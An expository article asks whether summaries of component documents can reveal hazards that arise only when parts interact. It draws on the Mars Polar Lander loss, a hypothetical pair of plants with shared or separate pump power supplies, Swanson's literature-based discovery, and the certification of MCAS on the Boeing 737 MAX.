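# Whether summarizing component documents can reveal hazards that arise only from component interactions

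## What is a hazard that arises only when parts interact?

Engineers usually document a complex system one part at a time. The team that designs a pump writes the pump's specification, the software group writes requirements for its own code, and safety assessors tend to work subsystem by subsystem. Anyone who needs an overview then has to combine these documents into a shorter one, and people now also use language models to do this. The summary can repeat the dangers that the separate documents mention. It is less clear whether it can also reveal a danger that none of them mentions, because some dangers arise only when parts interact.

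A *component* is any part of a system that someone specifies, builds or checks as a unit, such as a valve, a program, or a crew that follows a procedure. A *component document* describes one component. Examples include specifications, safety assessments, manuals, model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with trained AI models) and software manifests (lists of the packages that a program depends on). A *system overview* is a single text made by summarizing and merging many component documents.

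In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a state of a system that leads to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. A room full of gas is a hazard because a spark could cause an explosion, which is the harm. An *interaction hazard* arises from the way parts act on one another, and it can occur while every part works as specified.

Understanding Society's *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes an example from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, of a rule that the power must never be on when the access door is open. An open door is harmless by itself, and so is live power. Technicians need to get in, and the machine has to run. Only the combination can kill someone, so the rule that prevents it has to mention both parts. A document about the door could be correct and complete without including that rule, and so could a document about the power supply.

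After an accident caused by an interaction hazard, investigators could in principle test every part against its specification and find that each one passes. In more familiar accidents, a part breaks. If a tank leaks because a weld cracked, for example, the remedy is a stronger weld or a second tank. Leveson traces the discipline of system safety to accidents caused by interactions. In a passage that Understanding Society's *System safety* (2018) reproduces, she describes how the defence community applied standard safety techniques to its complex new systems and overlooked problems at the interfaces until losses and near misses exposed them.

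### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA launched Mars Polar Lander on 3 January 1999 towards the layered terrain near the planet's south pole. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor. On 3 December the spacecraft turned to its entry attitude, which pointed the antenna away from Earth. Controllers expected to hear from it again after touchdown but never did. JPL appointed a review board, which set out its findings in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

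The probable cause was the way the lander detected the ground. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the surface. The flight software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the thrust could tip the lander over. A signal from one of the three legs was enough to trigger the shutdown, because the lander might come down at an angle.

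JPL's board reconstructed the sequence as follows. About six minutes before the spacecraft entered the atmosphere, the software began to read every sensor 100 times a second. At an altitude of about 1,500 metres, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs sprang out, and the jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal. If a sensor read "on" twice in a row, the software stored a marker indicating that the leg had touched down. The signal then stopped, but no code cleared the marker.

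About a minute later, the radar detected that the lander had reached 40 metres, the altitude at which the software could start to act on the sensors. The software first checked the sensors for faults. Because the lander was still in the air, any sensor that read "on" twice in a row must be faulty, and the software would ignore it. The sensors had long since stopped reading "on", so they passed. The software now had a marker for touchdown, a healthy sensor and clearance to act on it, which met the three conditions for shutting the engines down. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second. The board's chair, Casani (2000), put the speed at impact at about 22 metres per second, against a planned 2.4, in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

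Whether a false signal set the marker depended on how long the signal lasted. Readings were 10 milliseconds apart, so a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never produce two positive readings in a row, while one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those lengths, if the timing of the readings was unrelated to the movement of the leg, the chance rises linearly with length, so a 12-millisecond signal would set the marker about one time in five and a 16-millisecond signal about six times in ten. JPL's board reported mean durations between 5 and 33 milliseconds across many tests. It also had results from two deployment tests on the next lander in the series, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The legs gave signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second, and the signals in either test would have caused an early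 shutdown.

### Which document held which fact

The engineers knew that the sensors gave a false signal when the legs deployed, and the project had the facts on file, spread over several records.

| Record | What it contained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements (change summary of September 1996) | Begin reading the sensors before entry; treat two readings in a row as touchdown; do not use the data until 12 metres above the surface (later 40) | A description of the false signal |
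| Software requirements specification | The reading rate, the two-reading rule and the check for failed sensors | The altitude rule and the false signal |
| Leg deployment test of 16 June 1997 | Evidence of the false signal | Its consequence for the software |
| Flight code, which the software team reviewed on 30 June 1997 | The stored marker | A line to clear the marker |

Each entry in the middle column had a sensible reason. The readings started early, for example, because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions. The altitude rule was meant to protect the engines against failed sensors and brief signals, but that purpose was not clear from its wording. The software specification omitted the rule, which was in the system requirements, so the programmers had no written reason to suspect anything that happened above 40 metres.

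The leg test and the code review were two weeks apart. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the false signal, did not attend the software reviews. The board suspected that the mechanical engineers had not passed on their results promptly, and that the software engineers may not have explained their detection logic to the mechanical engineers. It added that if the systems engineer had heard about the false signal, he or she might have thought the altitude rule already dealt with it. Someone reading the test report alongside the system requirements would have found both the danger and a rule that appeared to prevent it.

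Testing did not reveal the hazard either. On 4 June 1998 the team deployed the legs on the actual spacecraft with the touchdown code running. This was the right test, but an error in a wiring drawing had left the sensors wrongly connected, and the software received no signal from them. Technicians noticed the problem when they pushed up on the footpads and got no touchdown signal. They corrected the wiring and got a signal when they pushed again, but they did not repeat the deployment. Another test simulated a sensor stuck permanently on. The software marked that sensor as bad and ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the logic, even though it could not handle a sensor that went on and then off again. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) reports that neither the software specification nor the test plans called for a check against transient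 signals.

A mistake during a test run on the 2001 lander revealed the flaw. An engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early and released it on realising the error, but the engines still shut down. The 2001 project fixed the flaw with a single line of code that resets the marker to "false".

Reviewers identified the danger before the landing. After a sister spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, was lost in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior specialists to work through everything that could go wrong during descent. They had design packages, test records and interviews with the project's engineers, and their list included a premature touchdown signal. According to JPL, the contractor's description of the software's design and testing then left them with no concerns, but that description was wrong about what the code did. They delivered their final report on 1 December,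 two days before the lander arrived. The reviewers had found the hazard from documents and interviews, then dismissed it because of another document.

### How sure the cause is

The lander sent no data during its descent, because the project had left out the necessary transmitter coverage to save money. The board instead relied on tests of similar hardware and on the code. It considered 33 candidate failures and kept seven as plausible, including a heatshield pierced by a micrometeoroid, which would have been a component failure. It found the evidence for early engine shutdown compelling but could not rule out the others. Casani said it was almost certain that at least one leg had produced a false signal that the software accepted, which holds only if the lander was still healthy at that point. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, a separate panel, also judged the false signals the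 most probable cause, but noted that without the data there was no way to know how far down the lander got.

The uncertainty about the history barely weakens the example. Even if a micrometeoroid destroyed the lander first, tests on the 2001 lander showed that the hazard was in the design.

Whether every part worked as specified depends on which specification is used. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* reviewed five spacecraft losses, including this one, and concluded that in most of them the components had worked to specification but their combined behaviour was disastrous. Casani told Congress that the software "was not properly implemented". Both can be right, because they measure against different documents. The code broke the system requirement because it used sensor data from far above 40 metres. It satisfied the software specification by reading the sensors at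 the prescribed rate, marking as bad any sensor that was on when the check began, and reporting a landing after two consecutive readings from a good sensor. The specification did not require those readings to be recent. An interaction hazard can go unnoticed when two documents differ on what one part should do.

Slides for Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, available from the online research archive CPS-VO, list ways in which correct software can be unsafe. The code may implement a requirement that is dangerous for the system, the requirements may omit some behaviour that safety depends on, or the code may do something that no requirement mentions. Mars Polar Lander fits the second description best, and the third to a small degree.

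### System accidents and emergent properties

In the 1980s, the American sociologist Charles Perrow named accidents of this general kind *system accidents*, or normal accidents. A system accident is an unanticipated interaction of several failures in a complex system. Perrow attributed such accidents to two features. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene. The lander had both features. A rule about processor load interacted unexpectedly with the springing of a leg, and a lander that lost its engines at 40 metres would have hit the ground in a little over two seconds.

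Perrow also made the bolder claim that in systems with both features, such accidents will eventually happen however hard people try. Researchers who study "high reliability organizations" dispute this and point to complex operations with good safety records. The definition doesn't depend on who is right. Perrow's point about foresight is directly relevant to the use of documents. A system accident is easy to see afterwards but very hard to see beforehand, because there are too many possible paths to consider them all.

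Perrow's definition still refers to failures, but Leveson's does not require them. She writes that software accidents usually result from dysfunctional interactions among components. Her starkest example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its guidance software came from the older Ariane 4 and included a function that the new rocket did not need. When that function received a value it could not handle, the main guidance computer shut itself down. The backup shut down on the same value, as its designers intended. The rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. A backup is the classic protection against broken parts, but this one reproduced the problem. Leveson (2004) argues that accident models based on chains of events work well for physical failures in relatively simple systems, but are strained by newer kinds of system.

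From cases like these Leveson concludes that safety is an *emergent property*, one that belongs to the whole and not to any part. In a book quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014), Leveson writes that "Safety is a system property, not a component property". The Journal of Petroleum Technology explains emergence with ants. A single ant wanders about and dies, while a few thousand together build nests and divide up the work, and nobody could predict the colony's behavior by studying individual ants. Reliability, by contrast, can be measured on a single valve. A valve that opens on command every time is perfectly reliable, but whether it is safe depends on what lies downstream and who gives the command.

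This can be read in a stronger or a weaker way. The stronger reading, which Understanding Society finds in Leveson's systems theory, is that the properties of the whole cannot be reduced to the properties of the parts. If that were true without qualification, no one could find an interaction hazard from component documents alone, however carefully they read them. The weaker reading is that no single part's description settles whether the system is safe, but the descriptions together might, provided they also cover how the parts connect. The lander case requires only the weaker reading. Someone who knew the length of the false signal, the interval between readings, the two-reading rule, the order of events and the missing reset could work out the early shutdown by arithmetic. Methods such as STPA, a hazard analysis that Leveson built on the same theory, are designed to show people those relations.

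The question is whether a reader, human or machine, can use a set of component documents to write a system overview that names a hazard none of them states, and name it because of what the documents contain. The reader has general knowledge, such as how springs and gravity behave, but has no other information about the system and cannot run tests or ask an engineer. For Mars Polar Lander, the answer depends largely on which documents are included. The test report and the two sets of requirements give grounds for suspicion, since one protective sentence appears in only one of the sets. But only the code shows whether the software keeps an old signal, and the evidence there is a missing line.

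## Can a summary contain a hazard that none of its sources states?

A summary written only from its source documents can contain a hazard that none of them states, if the hazard follows from what they state together. Similarly, no rule of chess states that a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king. This follows from the rules, but a player who knows every rule by heart may still not know it.

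*Recombination* is restating, grouping or ranking what the documents already contain. A *joint inference* is a conclusion that follows from two or more documents together but from none of them alone. A hazard follows from a set of documents if every possible system that fits all their sentences has that hazard. It is a joint inference if, in addition, each document taken alone also fits some possible system that lacks the hazard.

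### What the documents settle and what they leave open

Suppose a pump's manual warns that the motor can catch fire if the pump runs for 30 seconds with its inlet valve closed. The plant's specification requires the controller to close that valve when the tank runs low and stop the pump 60 seconds later. Each document is sensible by itself, but together they describe a fire hazard every time the tank runs low. A reader can find the hazard just by comparing the two times.

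Other hazards follow only if the reader supplies an outside fact. In a food factory, one procedure might tell the night crew to pour bleach into a floor drain, while another tells the maintenance crew to flush acid descaler into the same drain at the same hour. Neither procedure mentions chlorine, so a reader who doesn't know that mixing bleach and acid releases it will see only two ordinary cleaning instructions. Under the definition, chemistry rules out the systems in which bleach and acid mix harmlessly, and all the remaining systems are dangerous.

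The fire and the chlorine are both *derivable hazards*. The boundary between them is blurred, because every reader needs some outside knowledge, if only of what "closed" means. It still matters in practice, because a chemist and an electrician will find different hazards in the same folder. A reader could derive the early engine shutdown on Mars Polar Lander with little more than arithmetic, provided that the folder included the flight code.

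An *undetermined hazard* depends on a fact that no document records, such as a cable route, the order in which two messages arrive, or what operators do at night. The documents therefore fit both systems that have the hazard and systems that don't.

### Two plants with identical documents

Two hypothetical plants, North and South, each cool a vessel with a main pump and a backup pump, and their files are identical. The specifications give each pump's flow and voltage, and the backup's adds that it starts when the main flow drops. Neither specification gives the pump's power source. At North, both pumps run off one switchboard, while at South each has its own. A switchboard failure at South stops one pump and the other can carry the load, but at North it stops both and leaves the vessel without cooling. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event disables both the equipment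 and its backup.

Let *f* be any procedure that turns a file of documents into a summary, and call the two files *D*<sub>N</sub> and *D*<sub>S</sub>. Since *D*<sub>N</sub> = *D*<sub>S</sub>, *f*(*D*<sub>N</sub>) = *f*(*D*<sub>S</sub>), so both plants get the same summary. If it states that one electrical fault can stop all cooling, it is wrong about South. If it states that no such fault can, it is wrong about North. If it leaves the subject out, it avoids error but does not warn North's managers of the danger. This is true whether the summarizer is a person, a committee, or a language model far better than any that exists, and more time or computing power would not change it.

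Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one file can yield different summaries on different days. This randomness does not solve the problem, because the odds of each summary are the same for both plants. Suppose that 100 plants have this file and ten of them share a supply. A procedure that reports the hazard with probability *p* will on average flag 10*p* of the ten real cases and 90*p* of the others. Its *recall*, the share of real hazards that it finds, is *p*. Its *precision*, the share of reported hazards that are real, is 10*p* / (10*p* + 90*p*), or 10% for any nonzero *p*. A procedure that always calls the supplies separate is right about 90 of the 100 plants but finds none of the hazards. A reader might infer from general knowledge that about one plant in ten is wired like North, but not which ones.

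According to the data-processing inequality in information theory, processing a text cannot increase the information it carries about something else. This limits *staged summarizing*, in which someone summarizes each document separately and then summarizes the summaries. If the summary of the pump manual leaves out the 30-second limit as a detail, the writer of the final overview cannot tell whether the limit was 30 seconds or 300. At 300 seconds the controller would stop the pump in plenty of time, so the writer cannot determine from the summaries whether the hazard exists, even though it followed from the original documents.

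A reader can't tell North from South while their files match. A wiring diagram in North's folder would make the files differ, and even an invoice for a single switchboard would be a strong hint. Whether a hazard can be determined therefore depends on the file as much as on the plant, and an engineer can sometimes make it determinable by asking for one more document.

### Naming a hazard without confirming it

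The file does support some sentences about the pumps that are true of both plants.

| Sentence in the summary | North (shared supply) | South (separate supplies) |
|---|---|---|
| One electrical fault can stop all cooling | True | False |
| No single electrical fault can stop all cooling | False | True |
| Cooling continues if either pump breaks down | True | True |
| If the pumps share a supply, one electrical fault can stop all cooling | True | True |

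The sentence that begins with "if" states a *conditional hazard*. It can be derived from the file and the knowledge that an electric motor stops without electricity, even though the hazard itself cannot. Someone at the plant can then check whether the pumps share a supply. A summary can therefore name a danger that none of its sources mentions, even one that depends on an unrecorded fact, as long as it presents the danger as a possibility.

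Editing can easily remove that caution. "Cooling continues if either pump breaks down" is true at both plants. An editor who shortens it to "cooling survives any single failure" makes it false at North. The change looks minor, but the new sentence is true only if the pumps have separate supplies, and a manager who trusts it has no reason to ask whether they do.

Conditional hazards are easy to produce, which limits their value. Fifty components make 1,225 pairs. Any two of them might share a power supply, cooling water, a room, a maintenance crew, a software library or a manufacturer, which makes 7,350 possibilities, more than anyone will check. Someone has to rank them, largely from general knowledge. A component and its backup belong near the top, since a backup is worth little if both fail together. Ranking doesn't help with a dependence that nobody has thought of. To write "if the pumps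 share a supply", a person or a model must first recognise that the supply could differ from one plant to another.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

The pumps and the drain are an invented example. The best-known evidence from real texts, written separately and with no thought of being combined, comes from medicine. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson coined the phrase *undiscovered public knowledge* for conclusions that remain implicit in published work because their premises sit in separate specialties. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a review of his legacy, finds it remarkable that he was not a physician, given what he went on to propose.

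Ten years later, Swanson revisited the idea with Neil Smalheiser in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996). They attribute the problem to scientists splitting into specialties small enough to follow as the literature grows. The literature can grow only as fast as the community that writes it, but the number of possible connections between its parts grows much faster, and most of these go unnoticed.

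In this pattern, one literature establishes that some factor A influences a bodily condition B, and another establishes that B influences a disease C. Anyone who read both could suspect that A influences C. Swanson and Smalheiser call two such literatures complementary. If neither cites the other, and later articles seldom or never cite them together, nobody may have considered them side by side. The method can show only that the link does not appear in print, not whether any scientist has thought of it.

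Swanson's first case concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood flow to the fingers shuts down in the cold. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. For example, a component of fish oil can make blood less viscous, and physicians had reported abnormally viscous blood in people with Raynaud's. Together, the two groups of articles suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil, which, according to Swanson, nobody had proposed.

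Swanson and Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to help with such searches. The user collects the titles of articles about A and about C from MEDLINE, the main database of medical literature. The program lists the words that the two sets share, except any on a list of about 5,000 that the designers had excluded in advance. The user then looks through the results for possible Bs and reads the articles behind them. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeats the exercise for fish oil and Raynaud's with modern tools, after removing any article that dealt with both subjects. The Raynaud's titles contained 4,554 distinct terms and the fish-oil titles 1,059, and 27 appeared in both sets. These included "blood viscosity", "platelet aggregation" and "vascular reactivity", all of which Swanson had identified by reading.

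Cutting thousands of terms to 27 is impressive, but the search began with the right pair. Researchers call this *closed discovery*, in which the user already has A and C and looks for what joins them. In *open discovery*, the user starts with only one of them and has to find the other. That is much closer to the position of someone who reads a plant's documents without knowing what is wrong with the plant.

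### What the trials found

A test of Swanson's hypothesis came soon. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. At each visit they measured blood flow in the fingers in air and in water baths from 40 °C down to 10 °C, and timed how long an attack took to start. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with the primary form, which occurs without an underlying disease, five of 11 on fish oil no longer had an attack at the six-week or twelve-week visit, against one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was secondary to another disease did not benefit.

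Swanson (1989) took the trial as support for his main point in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a letter to the journal that had published his analysis. Writers on the field often overstate the result by calling the hypothesis validated. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) pooled randomized trials by type of treatment, including three of essential fatty acids, the family that includes fish oil's active ingredients. It found no significant difference for any nutritional supplement and rated most of the trials in the field as negative or of poor quality. Fish oil did well for one group of patients in one small trial, but whether it is an effective treatment for Raynaud's is still an open question.

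Magnesium and migraine are a stronger example. In 1988 Swanson listed eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that moves across the surface of the brain and may play a part in migraine attacks. Another connection was through epilepsy, which some researchers had modeled in magnesium-deficient rats and others had associated with migraine. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than a dozen research groups had reported either low magnesium in people with migraine or improvement with supplements.

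*Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996) partly supported Swanson's proposed link. In its trial of 81 patients, attacks fell by 41.6% on magnesium and 15.8% on placebo. Later reviewers have been cautious. *Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis*, a systematic review, grades the treatment "possibly effective" after finding that one of the two most rigorous trials showed a significant drop in attacks. *Magnesium and Migraine* describes two earlier reviews. One found benefits in three of four trials but considered the evidence limited, and the other, from 2016, pooled ten studies of oral magnesium and found that it reduced the frequency and intensity of attacks. In *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention*, magnesium reduced severity more than any other supplement, by 3.56 points on a ten-point scale, but this estimate is based on few studies and has an uncertainty range of about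 0.5 to 6.5 points.

The chain from A to C is weaker than the one from the pump manual to the fire. Fish oil thins blood and Raynaud's patients have thick blood, but it does not follow that fish oil helps them. The thick blood might be a by-product of the disease, or the dose might be too small to matter. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that the aim was to "call attention to an apparently unnoticed association" that might deserve investigation, not to prove it. Swanson's inference was closer to a conditional hazard than to a derivable one, and confirming it required tests in patients. Engineering documents can support stronger chains, because a specification may state what a controller does on every low-tank alarm, whereas a medical article usually reports a tendency.

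Two of Swanson's later proposals were about harm. Clinical evidence had suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect people against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that the drug could also worsen patients' cognitive problems. They found no earlier report of this and alerted neuroscientists. In 2006 Swanson proposed that endurance athletes might face a higher risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with inflammation as the connecting term.

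### How often the pattern leads anywhere

A handful of good cases does not give a success rate. Most A–B–C chains are trivial or false, and their number grows quickly. If each concept has published links to 100 others, there are 10,000 two-step paths from any starting point and a million three-step ones. Small and Garfield (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, argued that Swanson had looked too narrowly and that the connection might run through a third literature on blood, with two intermediate terms instead of one. They accepted that longer chains would multiply the possible hypotheses and thought the variety might be a good thing, but it also means more hypotheses to test. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote of a "combinatorial explosion" of unnoticed connections, which they took as a sign of how much there was to find. It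 also makes the useful connections hard to pick out. They wrote that recognising a meaningful association took a high level of expertise in the subject, and they designed their software to assist that judgement.

The more damaging objection is that Swanson may have chosen subjects where he already had a suspicion, then used the literature to build a case for it. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on the field, points out that he had Raynaud's, migraines and chronic atrial fibrillation, and was a keen runner. It takes these details from *Rediscovering Don Swanson*, a memoir by his collaborator Smalheiser (2017). Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the fish-oil discovery in *Toward discovery support systems*, but the essay notes that replication attempts have also shown how much prior knowledge it takes to pick that link out of the rest.

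Two literatures can jointly suggest a conclusion regardless of why somebody read them, so the objection does not affect the inference itself. But it greatly affects what an unprompted reader could expect to find. An electrician who has seen a backup pump fail along with the main pump will immediately ask whether the two share a power supply. Someone without that experience could ask several thousand questions and has no reason to start with this one.

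One way to estimate a success rate is to make predictions from older papers and check them against later research. The essay describes a 2019 study in which Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts in materials science. The program represented each word as a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts ended up close together. The researchers then ranked materials by how close their formulas lay to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. To test the method, they repeated the ranking using only abstracts published up to a given year. Materials in the top 50 were on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen material to become the subject of thermoelectric research within five years. A fairer comparison is with materials whose simulated electronic structure already made them candidates, and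 the top 50 were three times as likely as those to be studied. Three of the top five materials in the 2009 ranking gave positive measurements within a decade.

This is better evidence than a list of successes because the researchers fixed the ranking without hindsight about any particular material. But it still mainly measures what scientists chose to study, and the literature that guided the program may also have guided those scientists.

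### Literature-based discovery with language models

*Literature-based discovery*, the field that grew out of Swanson's work, increasingly uses language models. A model can work from whole sentences, whereas Arrowsmith matched words in titles, and the user does not have to choose A and C beforehand. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* raises two doubts about this approach. One is that, without the intermediate steps, people have to check free-form claims that may contain subtle errors. The other is that training rewards a model for producing probable text, while a new finding is by definition improbable.

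The second doubt applies more to open-ended invention than to reading a file. "This pump will catch fire" is an unlikely sentence in general, but it is much more likely after one sentence that gives a 30-second limit and another that gives a 60-second delay. How reliably models draw such conclusions has to be measured, and tests of inference across documents exist.

Evidence from scientific discovery is still limited. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (April 2025) described the use of language models for generating hypotheses as "still in its nascent stages". *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (June 2025) explained why researchers wanted to move beyond older methods. The A–B–C model was not designed for very large, mixed collections, and its reliance on standardised vocabularies kept searches within subjects that those vocabularies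 already covered well.

*Innovation Discovery System for Networking Research* (March 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It presents SciNet, a system that retrieves existing methods from research papers and has a language model refine its ideas with them. SciNet's ideas scored higher than those of the same models working alone, across the models and research areas tested. With Google's Gemini, the quality score for ideas about traffic engineering, the routing of data through networks, rose by 42%. Ideas from the models alone tended to overlap with more existing approaches. So relevant documents helped the models produce better ideas than they did from general knowledge alone.

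The gain is in a score for ideas, though, and a good score doesn't confirm that an idea is correct. Swanson's fish-oil proposal would presumably have scored well for novelty and plausibility in 1986, but the trials still left it in doubt.

A safety reviewer has far fewer pairs of documents to compare than Swanson did. A file of fifty documents has 1,225 pairs, while MEDLINE's roughly 8 million records in 1996 made some 32 trillion. The reviewer may also be able to check a suspicion about a shared switchboard by walking through the plant, whereas checking Swanson's suspicion about fish oil took a trial. But Swanson had dozens of articles on each side of his link, so a mistake in one of them mattered little. A plant's file may describe each pump only once, so if the manual gives the wrong limit, every conclusion that depends on it will be wrong, and the reviewer will find no correction elsewhere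 in the file.

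## Did the certification documents for the Boeing 737 MAX reveal the hazard?

The documents that Boeing submitted for the 737 MAX did not reveal the hazard that destroyed two of the aircraft, at least not to the staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who had to approve them. The hazard arose from the interaction of a sensor, a piece of flight software and the pilots. Investigators have since described the documents in unusual detail, which makes it possible to work out what a better reading could have found.

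### What MCAS did

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing believed it had no time to design a replacement and chose to fit the 737 with larger engines. Because the aircraft sits close to the ground, engineers had to mount them further forward and higher up. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one required test, a tightening turn at high speed, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the rules require a smooth force.

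Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor near the nose indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabilizer. They *trim* the aircraft by adjusting the stabilizer itself, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. If the stabilizer moves far enough, the elevator cannot overcome it.

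The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. An earlier MCAS that Boeing had put on a US Air Force tanker read at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column.

As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the MAX's stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On the morning of 30 March 2016, programme managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Some three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to agree to drop MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The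 House committee that investigated the MAX could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

On both flights, one sensor reported an angle of attack that was far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. According to the FAA (2020), a pilot could move the stabilizer back with an electric trim switch, but when the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset and, if the sensor still read high, pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Even a brief touch of the switch restarted this cycle. Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount from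 its current position, so the movements could add up until the elevator could no longer counter them.

Angle-of-attack sensors gave false readings in both accidents, so not every part worked as specified. But these sensors sit on the outside of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges hit them. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. The previous model, the 737 NG, had the same sensing system, but the MAX added software that turned one bad reading into repeated nose-down commands.

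### Who read what

After the second crash, the FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how the FAA had certified the flight controls. The panel included members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing had submitted.

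The description of MCAS was split across several certification documents, partly because the MAX was legally a modification of an existing aircraft, the 737 NG, and many of its documents were revised versions of the NG's. The main papers fell under two certification plans, one for the stabilizer and one for the autopilot computers. The House committee reports that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose designated employees approved work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that supervised them had 24 engineers for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The certification also produced 88 "issue papers", formal records of questions that the manufacturer and the FAA had to settle, none of which dealt specifically with MCAS.

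Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed. The panel concluded that information about it was "so fragmented", and went to such "disconnected groups", that people had difficulty recognising what it implied. Boeing disputes that it hid anything. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to regulators as new, had reported its extension to low speeds, and had flown it with FAA personnel on board or observing. But the committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff planned to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because they thought emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact".

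The FAA could have known the name of MCAS, and even its speed range, without having the details in a form that anyone could analyse. The panel could not see the contents of the briefings, but it judged from the submitted documents that FAA engineers would not have learned which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. According to a government watchdog's report that the committee quotes, a draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash similarly found that an independent reviewer could not have understood from the safety assessment how MCAS was linked to other systems. The draft also found no breach of the rules.

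The Changed Product Rule made the gap likely. It requires a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft to reassess the parts it changes and any parts the change affects. The new MCAS software relied on the existing angle-of-attack sensor but did not affect it, so the rule did not require engineers to trace how the sensor could affect MCAS. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that the rule did not require an analysis of all interactions across the whole aircraft. The panel recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rule.

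### The four-second assumption

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a failure they are testing, typically one second to recognise it and three more to react, because they know it is coming. According to the panel, manufacturers seem to use the same figure as a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which should have been easy to overcome.

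The redesign made this calculation depend much more on the pilot. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so the original limit of 0.6 degrees would have stopped it after 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. The new limit of 2.5 degrees would not have stopped it until 9.3 seconds had passed, so only the pilot could keep the movement to about one degree.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second reaction time. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. In FAA studies, private pilots sometimes took minutes to recognise a malfunction and respond. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". From July 2015, Boeing recorded this in an internal coordination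 sheet, next to a typical reaction time of about four seconds. Boeing never sent the simulator result to the FAA, and no rule required it to.

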